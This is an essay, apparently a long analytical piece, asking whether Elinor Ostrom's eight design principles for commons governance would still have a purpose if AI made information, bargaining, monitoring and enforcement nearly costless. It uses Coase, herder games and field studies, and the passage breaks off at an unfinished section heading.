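# Would Ostrom's commons principles still have a purpose if enforcement cost almost nothing?

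## The eight principles, transaction costs and Coase's world without them

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and in which what one user takes is no longer available to others. Examples include mountain meadows where many households graze their cattle, fishing grounds, forests, irrigation canals and groundwater basins. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how the people who depend on such resources govern them. She found eight features, which she called design principles, in communities that had kept their pastures, forests and canals going for generations.

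Ostrom explains the principles' success largely by how they lower the transaction costs of getting information, watching other users and enforcing rules. If a machine lowered those costs anyway, whether the principles still had a purpose would depend on what each one is for and which costs the machine really removed.

### The meadow and the eight principles

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, models overuse as a game between two herders who share a meadow. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed through the season, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can sell at a private profit, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Whatever his neighbour does, a herder does better by overgrazing (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1), so two sensible herders end up with nothing instead of 10 each.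 The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this pattern famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Many writers who followed him concluded that only private ownership or a coercive government could prevent it.

Ostrom replied by looking at places where it had not happened. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, a regulation of 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found the rule still in force more than four centuries later, on land that had stayed productive throughout. The villagers knew about private property, since they owned their gardens, grainfields and vineyards privately, but they kept the high meadows in common.

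From Törbel and similar cases in Japan, Spain and the Philippines, Ostrom drew up her list:

1. Clear boundaries mark who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on what users may take fit local conditions, and fit what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors, who check both the resource and the users' behaviour, are users themselves or answer to the users.
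5. Rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, penalties that start low and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, from other users or from officials who answer to them.
6. Users and their officials have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the users organise their governance in nested levels, small units inside larger ones.

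The first seven principles appeared in all of Ostrom's long-lasting cases, and the eighth in the larger, more complex ones. She called the list "still quite speculative" and wrote that she was "not yet willing to argue" that the principles were necessary conditions for success, though she expected later work to find a necessary set with much the same core. Her cases show that lasting institutions tended to have these features, but not why. Cost may explain one feature but not another. *Ostrom Design Principles*, from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that now carries her name, also describes them only as characteristics of robust institutions, usually missing where a commons has failed.

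### Four costs that can fall separately

Transaction costs are the costs of gathering information, bargaining, agreeing, monitoring and enforcing, as distinct from production costs. The British economist Ronald Coase gave the idea its central place in economics. His paper *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) lists the steps in making a market deal: discovering whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and inspecting to make sure the other side keeps it. On a meadow, the labour of rebuilding a corral after an avalanche is a production cost, which costless bargaining would not reduce. The evening the villagers spend arguing over who must do the work is a transaction cost.

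Economists usually sort transaction costs by the stages of an exchange. In *The Problem of Externality*, Dahlman (1979) divides them into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. For a commons, it helps to split the last class in two, because detecting a breach and responding to it are different tasks. It also helps to group the costs of changing rules with bargaining costs. Ostrom calls the resources people spend on considering and making a rule change "transformation costs", and she treats them separately from the later costs of monitoring and enforcing the rule they adopt.

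| Cost | What it pays for on a meadow | What "nearly free" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learning how much grazing the grass can bear and what each household needs | Accurate answers about the land and the people, at once and for anyone who asks |
| Bargaining and rule change | Meetings, negotiation, drafting, winning consent | Users can reach or revise an agreement in no time, however many of them there are |
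| Monitoring | Counting cows, patrolling, checking dates | Every breach comes to light, with almost no false alarms, and nobody stands guard |
| Enforcement | Collecting fines, impounding animals, keeping outsiders off, running courts | A penalty reaches the offender at no expense to whoever imposes it |

Making enforcement nearly free does not lower the other three costs. If a collar turned back every unauthorised cow at the edge of the pasture, exclusion would cost almost nothing, but the villagers would still have to find out how many cows the pasture can carry and agree on whose cow stays home. Ostrom's study of the groundwater basins under Los Angeles contains a real case of this kind. The pumpers had courts that could enforce water rights, but they did not know how much water a basin could safely yield or how much the others were pumping, and under California law a pumper's rights could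 depend on those quantities.

In Ostrom's herder game, an outside enforcer, one that neither belongs to the group of users nor answers to it, can end the tragedy by fining every overgrazer 2 units. Overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour then earns 9 instead of 11, while restraint earns 10. Ostrom points out that this result depends on four separate assumptions: accurate information, good monitoring, reliable sanctions and free administration. She then considers an enforcer that sometimes misses overgrazers and sometimes fines herders who held back. With a fine of 2, restraint is the better choice only if an overgrazer's chance of punishment exceeds a restrained herder's by more than 50 percentage points. An enforcer that catches 70 per cent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 per cent of the others fails that test, even if it costs nothing to run. "Nearly free" monitoring therefore has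 to mean accurate as well as cheap monitoring to support any conclusion about the principles.

Dahlman would object to separating these costs so sharply. He argues that his three classes are all one cost, the loss from imperfect information. Policing, for example, costs money only because traders do not know in advance who will cheat. If they knew, they could write the contract accordingly or refuse to deal with the cheats. If this were true of a commons, a machine that supplied perfect information would eliminate all four costs.

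It seems much less plausible for a commons than for a market. A trader can walk away from a dishonest partner, but a herder who knows for certain that his neighbour will overgraze still shares the grass with him. Writing a better contract does not help much either unless somebody will enforce it. Ostrom describes a fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka where the local fishers badly wanted to keep newcomers out but could not, because the authorities would not enforce the rule excluding them. More information would not have solved that problem. So it is safer to assume that each of the four costs can fall without the others, and to ask which of them each principle saves.

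### Coase's thought experiment

According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase illustrated this with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, so at a dollar a ton, the third steer adds $3 of damage.

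Coase doesn't say what that steer is worth to the rancher, so suppose it brings him $2 a year after his other costs. If the law makes him pay for the $3 of damage it does, he would lose a dollar by keeping it, so he does without. If the law lets his cattle trample for free, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give the steer up, which leaves both men 50 cents better off. The herd stops at two either way. Now suppose the steer is worth $4. The rancher keeps it even if he must pay for the damage, and he also keeps it if he need not pay, because the farmer will never offer more than the $3 he stands to lose. In both examples, the law changes how much money each man ends up with but not the size of the herd.

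Coase insists that the law must first establish whether the rancher is liable, since the two men have nothing to trade until their rights are defined. Economists also disagree about how much the theorem covers. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of statements of it, many of them inconsistent with one another. In Medema's own version, rational agents with no transaction costs will always reach an efficient allocation. They will reach the same one under every starting distribution of rights only if further conditions hold, roughly that a change in someone's wealth does not change how much he values the thing at stake. That is a strong assumption when some herders are poor and others are rich.

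The theorem is about who holds a right, while Ostrom's principles concern the broader question of what kind of rights and rules people should have. The law professors Merrill and Smith extend the theorem to that question with what they call the Coase Corollary, which holds that in a world of zero transaction costs, people would maximise wealth regardless of the nature and scope of property rights. In such a world, the villagers of Törbel could have divided the high meadow among themselves, kept it in common or given it to a single owner, and costless bargaining would have led to efficient grazing in every case.

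Werin had already drawn a general conclusion from the thought experiment in 1991, when Coase received the Nobel prize in economics. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he said that without transaction costs "a great deal of legislation" would be pointless and firms would serve no purpose. On this view, transaction costs can explain the whole institutional structure of the economy. Werin was speaking of contracts, companies and courts, but nothing in his reasoning excludes other institutions, such as a village association that limits grazing.

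Coase disliked how other people interpreted his thought experiment. In *The real Coase theorems*, the economist Glenn Fox quotes Coase's 1988 protest that the zero-cost world others kept calling "Coasian" was really the world of standard economic theory, and "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave". In his prize lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) refers to "the infamous Coase Theorem" and calls it a stepping stone towards studying an economy with transaction costs.

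Fox reports that Coase thought economic institutions do not matter in a world without transaction costs, which is what Werin said. Coase complained that no such world existed, so economists who reasoned from it gave bad advice about the real one. That complaint loses much of its force if somebody eliminates transaction costs.

### The argument from superintelligence

Some people now expect at least a rough approximation of Coase's world without transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents in digital markets, makes a similar forecast for agents that search, negotiate and transact on a person's behalf. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, applies the idea to a society with human-level AI.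 A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, would presumably lower these costs further. It might be much like the outside enforcer in Ostrom's game, which had perfect information and no running costs, and which she treated as a convenient fiction.

Put next to Ostrom's own account of why her principles work, this gives an argument in three steps:

1. The design principles exist to save transaction costs.
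2. A superintelligence removes those costs.
3. So the design principles lose their reason.

The second step is less uniform than it sounds. Obadia pictures many agents, each holding its owner's private information and pursuing its own objectives, rather than one all-knowing machine. Bargaining costs then become very low while knowledge stays scattered, so a principle that saves those costs could become redundant while one that gathers local knowledge remained useful. The full conclusion therefore requires showing that all four costs fall far enough.

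The first step needs even more care, because the conclusion follows only if saving transaction costs is the *whole* reason for a principle. A cost rationale is a reason that holds only because the principle saves such costs. Some of the eight principles may have no other rationale. If disputes cost nothing to settle anywhere, for example, it is hard to see at first glance why they should be settled locally. Other principles may have no significant cost rationale, or may have one alongside a different kind of reason. The fourth principle seems to have both kinds. Users who watch each other while they work are cheap monitors, and a perfect sensor would remove that advantage. But the principle also requires monitors to be accountable to the users. Users might want this of whoever runs a sensor as much as of a human guard, since whoever controls the record of who broke the rules has power over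 everyone in it.

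## Which costs each principle saves

Ostrom provides the best evidence that the principles exist to save transaction costs. In the last chapter of *Governing the Commons*, she asks why some groups of users change their rules when overuse threatens and others do not. A large part of her answer is the cost of agreeing on a new rule and then enforcing it.

### The price of a new rule

Users incur transformation costs before a new rule benefits them. If they expect these costs to exceed the benefits, they keep the old rule, even if they all know that the new one would be better for them once in place.

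Transformation costs rise with the number of people who make the decision, the variety of their interests and the share of them who must consent. Skilful leaders lower the costs, and confrontational bargaining raises them sharply. Setting up a private association to discuss common problems costs far less than creating a local public body that can tax everyone in its area. Governments can also raise the costs. Under a highly centralised government, users have to persuade an official either to change the rule everywhere or to make an exception for them, which means waiting in offices and sometimes paying bribes. Where the law sets out a procedure by which users can make their own rules, they can at least estimate the costs in advance. If they need 1,000 signatures on a petition, for example, an experienced organiser can tell them roughly what collecting the signatures will cost.

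Principle 7, under which governments respect the users' right to make their own institutions, saves the trip to the official's office. Principle 8, nested levels, saves bargaining costs. A few farmers who draw water from the same small canal can organise easily because they live near one another. Joining several such groups then takes much less bargaining than organising all the farmers from nothing. Several of the Spanish irrigation systems, the largest of which had about 13,500 irrigators, have three or four levels.

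Principle 3, which lets most users take part in changing the rules, fits the cost account less neatly because it makes bargaining more costly. Ostrom follows the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued that requiring more people to consent to a change raises the cost of deciding but reduces what people protected by the existing rules stand to lose. Participation yields a net saving only if it later reduces other costs by more than it adds to bargaining, and Ostrom gives two reasons to think it does. Users who write their own rules learn from experience to choose ones they can enforce, and rules that officials impose on people who find them useless or unfair cost more to police. If enforcement became free, both savings would vanish, and the extra bargaining would need another justification, such as protecting people from changes that hurt them.

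### Rules that make watching cheap

Monitoring and enforcement costs continue for as long as the rule does. Even small costs can leave a rule unenforced because of who bears them. Ostrom quotes the political theorist Jon Elster's observation that punishing someone is nearly always costly to the punisher, while the benefits spread across the whole group. The same is true of monitoring. A herder who spends his evening on patrol protects everyone's grass, so each herder would rather leave the patrol to someone else. If they all do, nobody enforces the rule, even though enforcing it would have cost far less than the grass was worth.

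Yet the users in Ostrom's long-lasting cases did watch one another. She concludes that watching must have cost them less than theorists had supposed, or benefited the watcher more, or both.

Ostrom's clearest example of monitoring that takes little extra effort is irrigation by rotation. In Murcia and Orihuela in Spain, each farmer may open his gate for a fixed period. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, and the next farmer would like to start a little early. Both are at the gate when the turn changes because each wants all the water due to him, so each stops the other from cheating without spending extra time on guard duty. The anthropologist Paul Trawick found something similar in a Peruvian village where farmers water one section of the land completely before moving to the next, so neighbours can see each other irrigate.

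The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had to invent an arrangement of this kind. In the early 1970s about 100 of them were competing for the best sites, at times violently, which was driving up the cost of fishing. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on this system. Each September they list every usable site and every licensed fisher, whether or not he belongs to the cooperative. They space the sites so that the nets at one do not block the fish on their way to the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May, so that all have an equal chance at the migrating fish.

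To cheat, a fisher with a poor site for the day would have to go to a good one. But the fisher entitled to that site will almost certainly be there early, since he has been waiting for his turn. The others will take his side because they want the same protection when their own turns come. The fishers leave a copy of the agreed list of sites with the mayor and the local police, but they enforce it themselves. They have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse, at very little cost, so Alanya had the kind of arena that principle 6 calls for without having to build one.

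Some rules are easy to police even when no rival is standing by. The Swiss and Japanese villages that Ostrom studied set opening and closing dates for their commons. Anyone who sees a cow on the meadow before opening day knows that its owner has broken the rule and can challenge him. An individual quota is much harder to check, because somebody has to know how much each user has taken since the season began, and nobody can tell that by glancing at a fishing boat. More generally, Ostrom argues that a rule forbidding an act to everyone requires less information than a rule that depends on who is acting and why. Limits on fishing gear, such as those in Nova Scotia, are likewise easier to check than limits on the catch.

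Monitoring costs depend on the resource as well as the rule. Large resources cost more to patrol, and nobody can fence most fisheries. But monitoring costs little if all the boats land at one harbour, where anyone can see what each has caught. Boundaries, the subject of principle 1, can be expensive to find but cheap to use afterwards. Mapping an underground water basin takes costly geological work, but once the pumpers know where the basin ends, the owner of an unauthorised well will have trouble hiding it, and the main remaining expense is taking him to court.

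### What a model with a free enforcer leaves out

Ostrom concludes from these cases that analysts who assume an outside enforcer with no costs, as in one of her own herder games, overlook that the users' rules may have "a major effect on the costs" of monitoring, whoever does it. The cost of monitoring a fishery depends on what has to be checked. If a hundred fishers have individual quotas, somebody has to weigh their catches, which is unnecessary under Alanya's rotation.

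Much of this supports the cost account. The users put ingenuity into making cheating easy to see, which would have been unnecessary if cheating were easy to see under any rule. They might also have chosen different rules. An opening date is a crude way to protect grass, since by itself it doesn't limit how much the cows eat after that date. Villagers presumably accepted this partly because dates are so easy to police. With free and accurate monitoring, they could switch to a finer rule, such as a daily allowance for each household that changes with the weather. They would still need rules that suited the meadow, as principle 2 requires.

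But the Alanya rotation also shares out the good sites equally and keeps the boats from spoiling one another's catch. Perfect monitoring would do neither, so the fishers might well keep the rotation.

### The eight principles one by one

Ostrom gives reasons of both kinds for most of the principles, often within the same few pages. The table separates them.

| Principle | Cost saved | How the principle saves it | Ostrom's reasons other than cost |
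|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Monitoring, enforcement | Users can recognise an outsider or an unauthorised well | People who look after the resource can expect to keep the benefits |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Monitoring, enforcement | Users accept rules that work and seem fair, so these need less policing | Different water supplies need different rules, and those who get most water pay most of the fees |
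| 3. Users take part in changing rules | Information, later enforcement | Users know local facts and learn which rules they can enforce | Users can adapt the rules to their setting, and the need for wide consent protects people from harmful changes |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Monitoring | Users watch one another as they work | Users can dismiss a guard who neglects the job, and each user learns whether the others comply |
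| 5. Graduated sanctions | Enforcement | A small fine is often enough for an occasional offender | A heavy fine on someone in unusual trouble breeds resentment |
| 6. Local ways to settle disputes | Enforcement | Users get a quick decision close to home | Honest people disagree about what a rule means, and users stop obeying rules they consider unfair |
| 7. Governments respect the users' right to organise | Rule change, enforcement | Users need no special permission and can enforce their own rules | Nobody can ask the government to overturn the local rules |
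| 8. Nested levels | Bargaining | Small groups form cheaply and then combine | A side canal and the main waterworks have different problems and need different rules |

Every principle saves some cost, so the first step of the argument from superintelligence is well supported. It is less clear whether the reasons in the last column are independent of cost. A defender of the cost account could say that the resentment in row 5 matters only because resentful users are harder to police. That seems fair, because Ostrom worries that heavy fines make people less willing to conform, and an enforcer that could secure conformity at no cost would not need anyone to be willing.

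The reply also works for principle 4, at least for the reasons in the table. Ostrom values the users' power to dismiss guards because it keeps the guards alert, but a perfect sensor would never have lapses to prevent. She values what users learn from monitoring because it lets them judge whether they can safely keep obeying the rules. She borrows Margaret Levi's term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for obeying by choice, on condition that others obey too and that those who do not can be punished. A sensor could supply that information to everyone. Ostrom remarks that if one assumed complete information, it would be difficult to explain why users monitor each other at all. That remark is probably the book's strongest support for the view that cheap detection would make a principle redundant.

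Principles 1 and 2 would still have a purpose if enforcement were free, because users would still have to decide who may use a meadow and how much each household should pay towards the canal.

Ostrom also does not treat cost as the factor that matters most. She lists six conditions that make a remote group, left alone by its government, more likely to improve its rules. Low costs of information, rule change and enforcement come fourth, after a shared belief that everyone will suffer without a new rule, a proposal that affects most users in similar ways, and a high value placed on being able to use the resource in future. She calls the order weak, and it concerns whether people will adopt rules, not why the rules work once adopted. Even so, someone who thought that cost explained nearly everything would be unlikely to rank it fourth.

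### What communities spend

Field researchers have tried to measure these costs. In *Measuring Transaction Costs of Fisheries Co-Management*, Kuperan, Mustapha and colleagues (1998) studied a fishery on San Salvador Island in the Philippines that the government and the users managed together. They divided its transaction costs into the costs of information, collective decisions and collective operation, and wrote that nobody had collected such data before.

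*Transaction Costs of a Community-Based Coastal Resource Management Program* (Sumalde and Pedroso, 2001) examines a larger programme in San Miguel Bay, also in the Philippines, in which 38 local people's organisations worked with municipal governments and others. It counts the time people spent on planning, follow-up and monitoring as a transaction cost, and counts the direct expenses of the programme's activities separately. According to EEPSEA's summary of the study, *Paying the price for partnership* (2001), Sumalde and Pedroso valued the time of the organisations' members at what they could have expected to earn from fishing, and everyone else's at actual wages.

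On this measure, transaction costs made up 37 per cent of the total cost of the programme. In the phase when the participants put their plans into practice, the share was 86 per cent, partly because the programme had set aside very little money for direct expenses in that phase, so people's time made up most of the total. The people's organisations bore the largest share of the transaction costs. Sumalde and Pedroso also put a value on the time spent on each activity in San Miguel Bay, from planting mangroves to farming seaweed. Law enforcement accounts for about 95 per cent of the total, or 14.8 million of 15.5 million pesos.

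*Transaction Costs and Common Property Forest Management* (Adhikari, 2004) found a smaller overall burden in Nepal. Adhikari surveyed 309 households in eight groups that managed community forests, and valued their time at the local farm wage. Monitoring again took the most time, at about 10 days a year for the average household. Gathering information took 5.6 days, travel 5.1 and meetings 4.3. Adhikari also includes 5.6 days of planting, weeding and similar maintenance, which is usually defined as a production cost.

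| Households in Adhikari's survey | Transaction costs per year (Nepalese rupees) | Share of the household's total forest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 816 | 14% |
| Middle | 1,227 | 12% |
| Rich | 1,913 | 9% |

Rich households spent more on running the commons, partly because they took more part in decisions. But they also spent far more on harvesting, so transaction costs were a smaller share of their total costs. The differences between the shares are only just statistically significant. Adhikari used one wage for everybody, on the grounds that rich and poor in these villages do much the same work. If rich people's time was worth more, the table understates their costs.

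Eliminating transaction costs would reduce what the forest costs the average household in Nepal by about an eighth, a useful but modest saving. This figure probably understates the benefit because it covers only groups that managed to organise. It leaves out villages where the costs were so high that people never reached an agreement and lost the forest.

A more basic limitation is that the measurements record only what people spent under their existing institutions. Calculating what a design principle saved would also require an estimate of what the same people would have spent under different institutions. Adhikari says he lacked adequate data for a direct comparison with centrally managed forests.

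Some of the time may also have been useful. In San Miguel Bay, higher transaction costs were associated with better performance in the early stages and worse performance later. Perhaps the first meetings built working relationships, while the later ones mostly took time away from fishing. People may also prefer the slow method. The development researcher Frances Cleaver reported that villagers in Zimbabwe would rather spend more time negotiating a consensus than set up and impose sanctions. They might not want to save that time, even though it counts as a transaction cost.

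### Do the principles work because they are cheap?

The link between Ostrom's principles and success is fairly well established. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that evaluated the principles directly or indirectly, and drew 77 cases from the detailed ones. They split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each, giving 11 features. For each case, where the evidence allowed, they recorded which features the community had and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term.

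For every feature, the cases that fitted Ostrom's theory outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least two to one. The evidence was strongest for monitors who were users or answered to them. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. The evidence was weakest for nested levels. Of the 40 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 that lacked them, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

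Having accountable monitors predicted success better than having monitors of any kind, though 32 of the 42 communities with any monitors succeeded. This is weak evidence that accountability matters for its own sake, because the two comparisons draw on different sets of cases and cost could explain the gap. Cox and colleagues describe two Nepalese forests with paid guards. In one, the households hired, paid and supervised the guards themselves. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The users may have objected to guards they could not control, or the guards may have done less work. Either explanation fits the outcome in the two forests, but only the second would no longer apply if a machine did the guarding.

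Cox and colleagues favour the explanation that the principles reduce uncertainty about what other people will do, which allows trust to grow, and that trust then sustains cooperation. Cost is not central to this explanation, which predicts the same pattern of successes and failures as the cost account.

Even the direction of cause and effect can be unclear. The review includes a study by Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, where forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. Agrawal and Chhatre thought this was because villagers were more likely to hire a guard when their forest was already in poor condition.

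To find out whether a principle depends on cost, a researcher would have to study places where the cost fell and little else changed. If a village replaced its forest patrols with cameras, for instance, the researcher would check whether people still insisted on choosing who watched the screens.

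## Monitoring: what changes when detection is cheap and accurate

Under principle 4, monitors are users or answer to them. Cheap, accurate detection challenges this principle more directly than the others, because an outside enforcer with a perfect sensor would not need users to watch one another. The herder games in Ostrom's first chapter show how accurate such an enforcer has to be, and how it would still differ from the users' own arrangements if both cost nothing.

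### How accurate an enforcer has to be

In the herder game, whose payoffs without rules are 10, 11, 0 and −1, suppose that an outside enforcer charges a fine F. It punishes an overgrazer with probability y, and mistakenly punishes a restrained herder with probability x. A herder's average earnings are then:

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 10 − Fx | −1 − Fx |
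| He overgrazes | 11 − Fy | 0 − Fy |

In both columns, overgrazing brings in 1 unit more than restraint and costs F(y − x) more in fines. So restraint is the better choice, whatever the neighbour does, only if F(y − x) exceeds 1.

Ostrom sets the fine at 2, so the chance of fining a rule-breaker (y) has to exceed the chance of fining someone who followed the rules (x) by more than 0.5. In her numerical example the enforcer makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so x = 1 − y. The condition becomes 2(2y − 1) > 1, so the enforcer has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

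Her example is an enforcer that is right 70 per cent of the time. If both herders hold back, each earns 9.4, because each loses an average of 0.6 to mistaken fines. Either of them could earn 9.6 by overgrazing. A herder who holds back beside an overgrazer ends up with −1.6, and two overgrazers end up with −1.4 each. So both overgraze, and both are worse off than they would have been with no enforcer at all, when they would at least have earned 0. (Ostrom's text gives −1.6 as the payoff when both overgraze, while her payoff diagram gives −1.4. The diagram is right, since 70 per cent of 2 is 1.4.)

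An enforcer could make up for poor detection with heavier fines, but these would also cost herders who obey, because the enforcer fines some of them by mistake. For each fine, the table shows the accuracy an enforcer has to exceed to deter overgrazing, and what a herder who obeys earns on average at that accuracy.

| Fine | Accuracy the enforcer must exceed | Average earnings of a restrained herder |
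|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 90% | 9.9 |
| 2 | 75% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 5.5 |
| 21 | 52% | 0 |

With a fine of 21, an enforcer that is barely better than a coin toss can stop overgrazing, but the herders then earn no more than they did without rules. An enforcer that never errs needs a fine only slightly above 1, and nobody has to pay it. Accurate detection would therefore benefit the herders, whoever supplied it.

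### When both kinds of enforcement are free

Ostrom's alternative to the outside enforcer is a contract that the herders write themselves. Before they put any animals on the meadow, they negotiate how to share the grazing and e, the cost of enforcing their agreement. The contract binds them only if both consent, so each can veto a proposal that gives him less than an equal share. They end up splitting the grazing and the cost equally. Each earns 10 minus his share of e, so the contract is worth having as long as that share is below 10.

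If e is 2, each herder earns 9 under the contract, compared with 10 under a flawless outside enforcer. But Ostrom points out that the outside enforcer looks better only because the game doesn't include its costs. She also thinks the herders have better information. They use the same meadow year after year, know roughly how much grass it grows, see what their neighbours do, and have a reason to report anyone who breaks the contract. If they hire a private arbitrator to enforce it, as professional sports leagues do with their rules, the arbitrator may not need to employ monitors. A government agency has to hire monitors and then make sure they do their jobs.

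A free and perfect sensor would remove that advantage. If the outside enforcer makes no mistakes and e is zero, each herder gets 10 under either arrangement and has no reason to prefer one on grounds of cost or accuracy.

An outside enforcer still decides who may graze, when, and with how many animals, while under the contract the herders decide this themselves. The difference doesn't affect the payoffs in Ostrom's games because she assumes, for the sake of argument, that the enforcer knows how many animals the meadow can feed. Suppose instead that the enforcer sets the limit at half the right number and imposes a fine heavy enough to make the herders obey. If profits rise in proportion to the size of the herd, each herder earns 5 instead of 10, and better detection only makes it harder to exceed the mistaken limit. If the limit is too high, the herders can ruin the meadow without breaking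 a rule.

The herders' veto gives them some protection against such mistakes. A herder who thinks a proposed contract rests on wrong or biased information can refuse to sign it and be sure of earning at least 0. He has no such guarantee under an outside enforcer. But the herders can still easily agree on a wrong limit, because, as Ostrom acknowledges, they may misjudge the meadow themselves.

She also imagines several arbitrators competing for the herders' business, in which case the herders would choose the cheapest. If all the arbitrators worked for free, the herders would have to choose on other grounds, such as whether they trust an arbitrator to enforce only what they agreed.

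An outside authority that installs sensors on a meadow may not realize that it is replacing an existing way of enforcing rules. Ostrom warns that analysts who see no government agency at work on a commons often assume that nobody enforces rules there, and so overlook a working contract.

### Why some cheating survives while watching costs anything

The herder games treat the chances of punishment as fixed, but someone has to decide whether to monitor. Ostrom and the theoretical biologist Franz Weissing studied that decision in models of irrigation systems published in 1991 and 1993. A farmer whose turn it is can take more water than he is due, and the farmers waiting for their turns choose whether to check on him. The 1993 models add guards. In general, some theft persists in these models, but it becomes less common as monitoring gets cheaper.

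A simplified version with one waiting farmer shows why. Suppose that a check costs him c and exposes a theft with probability d. If he catches his neighbour he gains R, from the water he recovers and perhaps a reward. When the neighbour steals with probability s, a check is worth s × d × R on average. If that is more than c, the waiting farmer always checks, and stealing stops paying as long as the penalty is stiff enough. But if the neighbour never steals, checking is a waste of effort, so the waiting farmer stays at home and stealing pays again. The two reach a balance only when a check is worth exactly what it costs:

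s = c / (d × R)

If a check costs 1 and always exposes a theft, and catching a thief is worth 10, the neighbour steals on one turn in ten. If a camera reduces that cost to 0.1, he steals on one turn in a hundred.

The penalty does not appear in the formula, but it affects how often the waiting farmer checks. Suppose that stolen water is worth 4 to the thief and the penalty for getting caught is 8. The thief is then indifferent between stealing and not stealing when the farmer checks half of all turns. If the penalty is 16, checking a quarter of them is enough, so the farmer checks less often and the rate of theft stays the same. A heavier fine reduces theft in this model only if some of the money goes to the person who checks.

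Many communities reward the people who catch offenders. In the Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom describes, guards keep part of the fines, and in the Japanese villages, the detectives who patrol the commons keep the sake they collect from offenders. She adds that a user who catches someone gains status as a protector of the commons. These rewards all raise R. If checking were free, theft would fall to zero even when R was very small, and the community could stop offering rewards. The cost account of the principles seems correct on this point.

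In the simplified model, once a farmer detects a theft, the water is returned and the thief is penalised without further effort from the farmer. Suppose instead that a sensor reports every theft for free, but the waiting farmer must give up time or face danger to stop it. Call this burden k. If he gains more than k by stepping in, he always does so, and his neighbour does not steal. If he gains less, he never steps in, and his neighbour steals on every turn even though the sensor reports it. Perfect detection therefore ends the theft only if somebody who receives the alert has both the power and a good enough reason to act on it.

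### What users learn by watching

In Ostrom's account, monitoring deters rule-breaking and also shows users whether others are obeying. Levi applied the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance to taxpayers, who pay as long as they think that the government is keeping its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Users who obey on similar terms need this information. Ostrom argues that a user who patrols and finds no offenders has learned something valuable to him personally, which is that he can safely go on obeying. Earlier theorists had assumed that he had spent his time for nothing.

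A trusted public feed could give him the same knowledge, for example by listing each morning which households had cows on the meadow and how many. In some ways it would inform users better than a patrol, because it would reach all of them instead of only the one who went out, and each would know that the others had seen the same figures.

A herder who counts the cows himself does not have to trust anyone else's report, but one who relies on a sensor feed has to trust its operator to report the operator's own cousin's cows as faithfully as everyone else's. He can check the feed against what he sees if he still passes the meadow in the course of his work. Users who watch one another as a by-product of their work, like the fishers of Alanya, could audit the sensors without extra work. Cheap sensors could therefore eliminate the need for patrols and still leave users with a reason to watch one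 another.

Accurate information can also weaken compliance. Suppose that 70 of 100 herders obey the rules because each believes that at least 80 do. Accurate monitoring data would show them that only 70 do, and all 70 might stop obeying. The same data would help if 90 herders were obeying but rumours of widespread cheating were about to make them stop.

Real users may be less mechanical than this. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was breaking the rules of the commons by sneaking in at night and cutting trees that were too large, and almost everyone knew it. The political scientist Margaret McKean, whose work Ostrom quotes, found that this did not lead to unrestrained cutting. People took wood out of desperation and tried to limit what they took. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they expected the trouble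 to pass without lasting harm. The villagers would have learned little from a sensor that counted felled trees. They held back because they understood why their neighbours were cutting, which a count would not have shown them.

During a severe drought in Shiwa, another Japanese village, a farmer could gain a great deal by breaking a dike to get water illegally, and even the guards were tempted. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. A reliable alarm would have spared them many nights outdoors, provided they could have reached a broken dike in time.

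*Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared a mandatory system for sharing information with two voluntary ones in a laboratory game. It found that a voluntary system could bring average extraction below the level under the mandatory one. Perhaps players who choose to reveal what they have taken also signal that they mean to cooperate, which they can't do if disclosure is automatic. An always-on sensor would remove that signal. This is one experiment, and the explanation is a guess, but it is a reason to doubt that a sensor feed would provide everything users get from keeping one another informed.

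### Alerts and paid monitors in the villages

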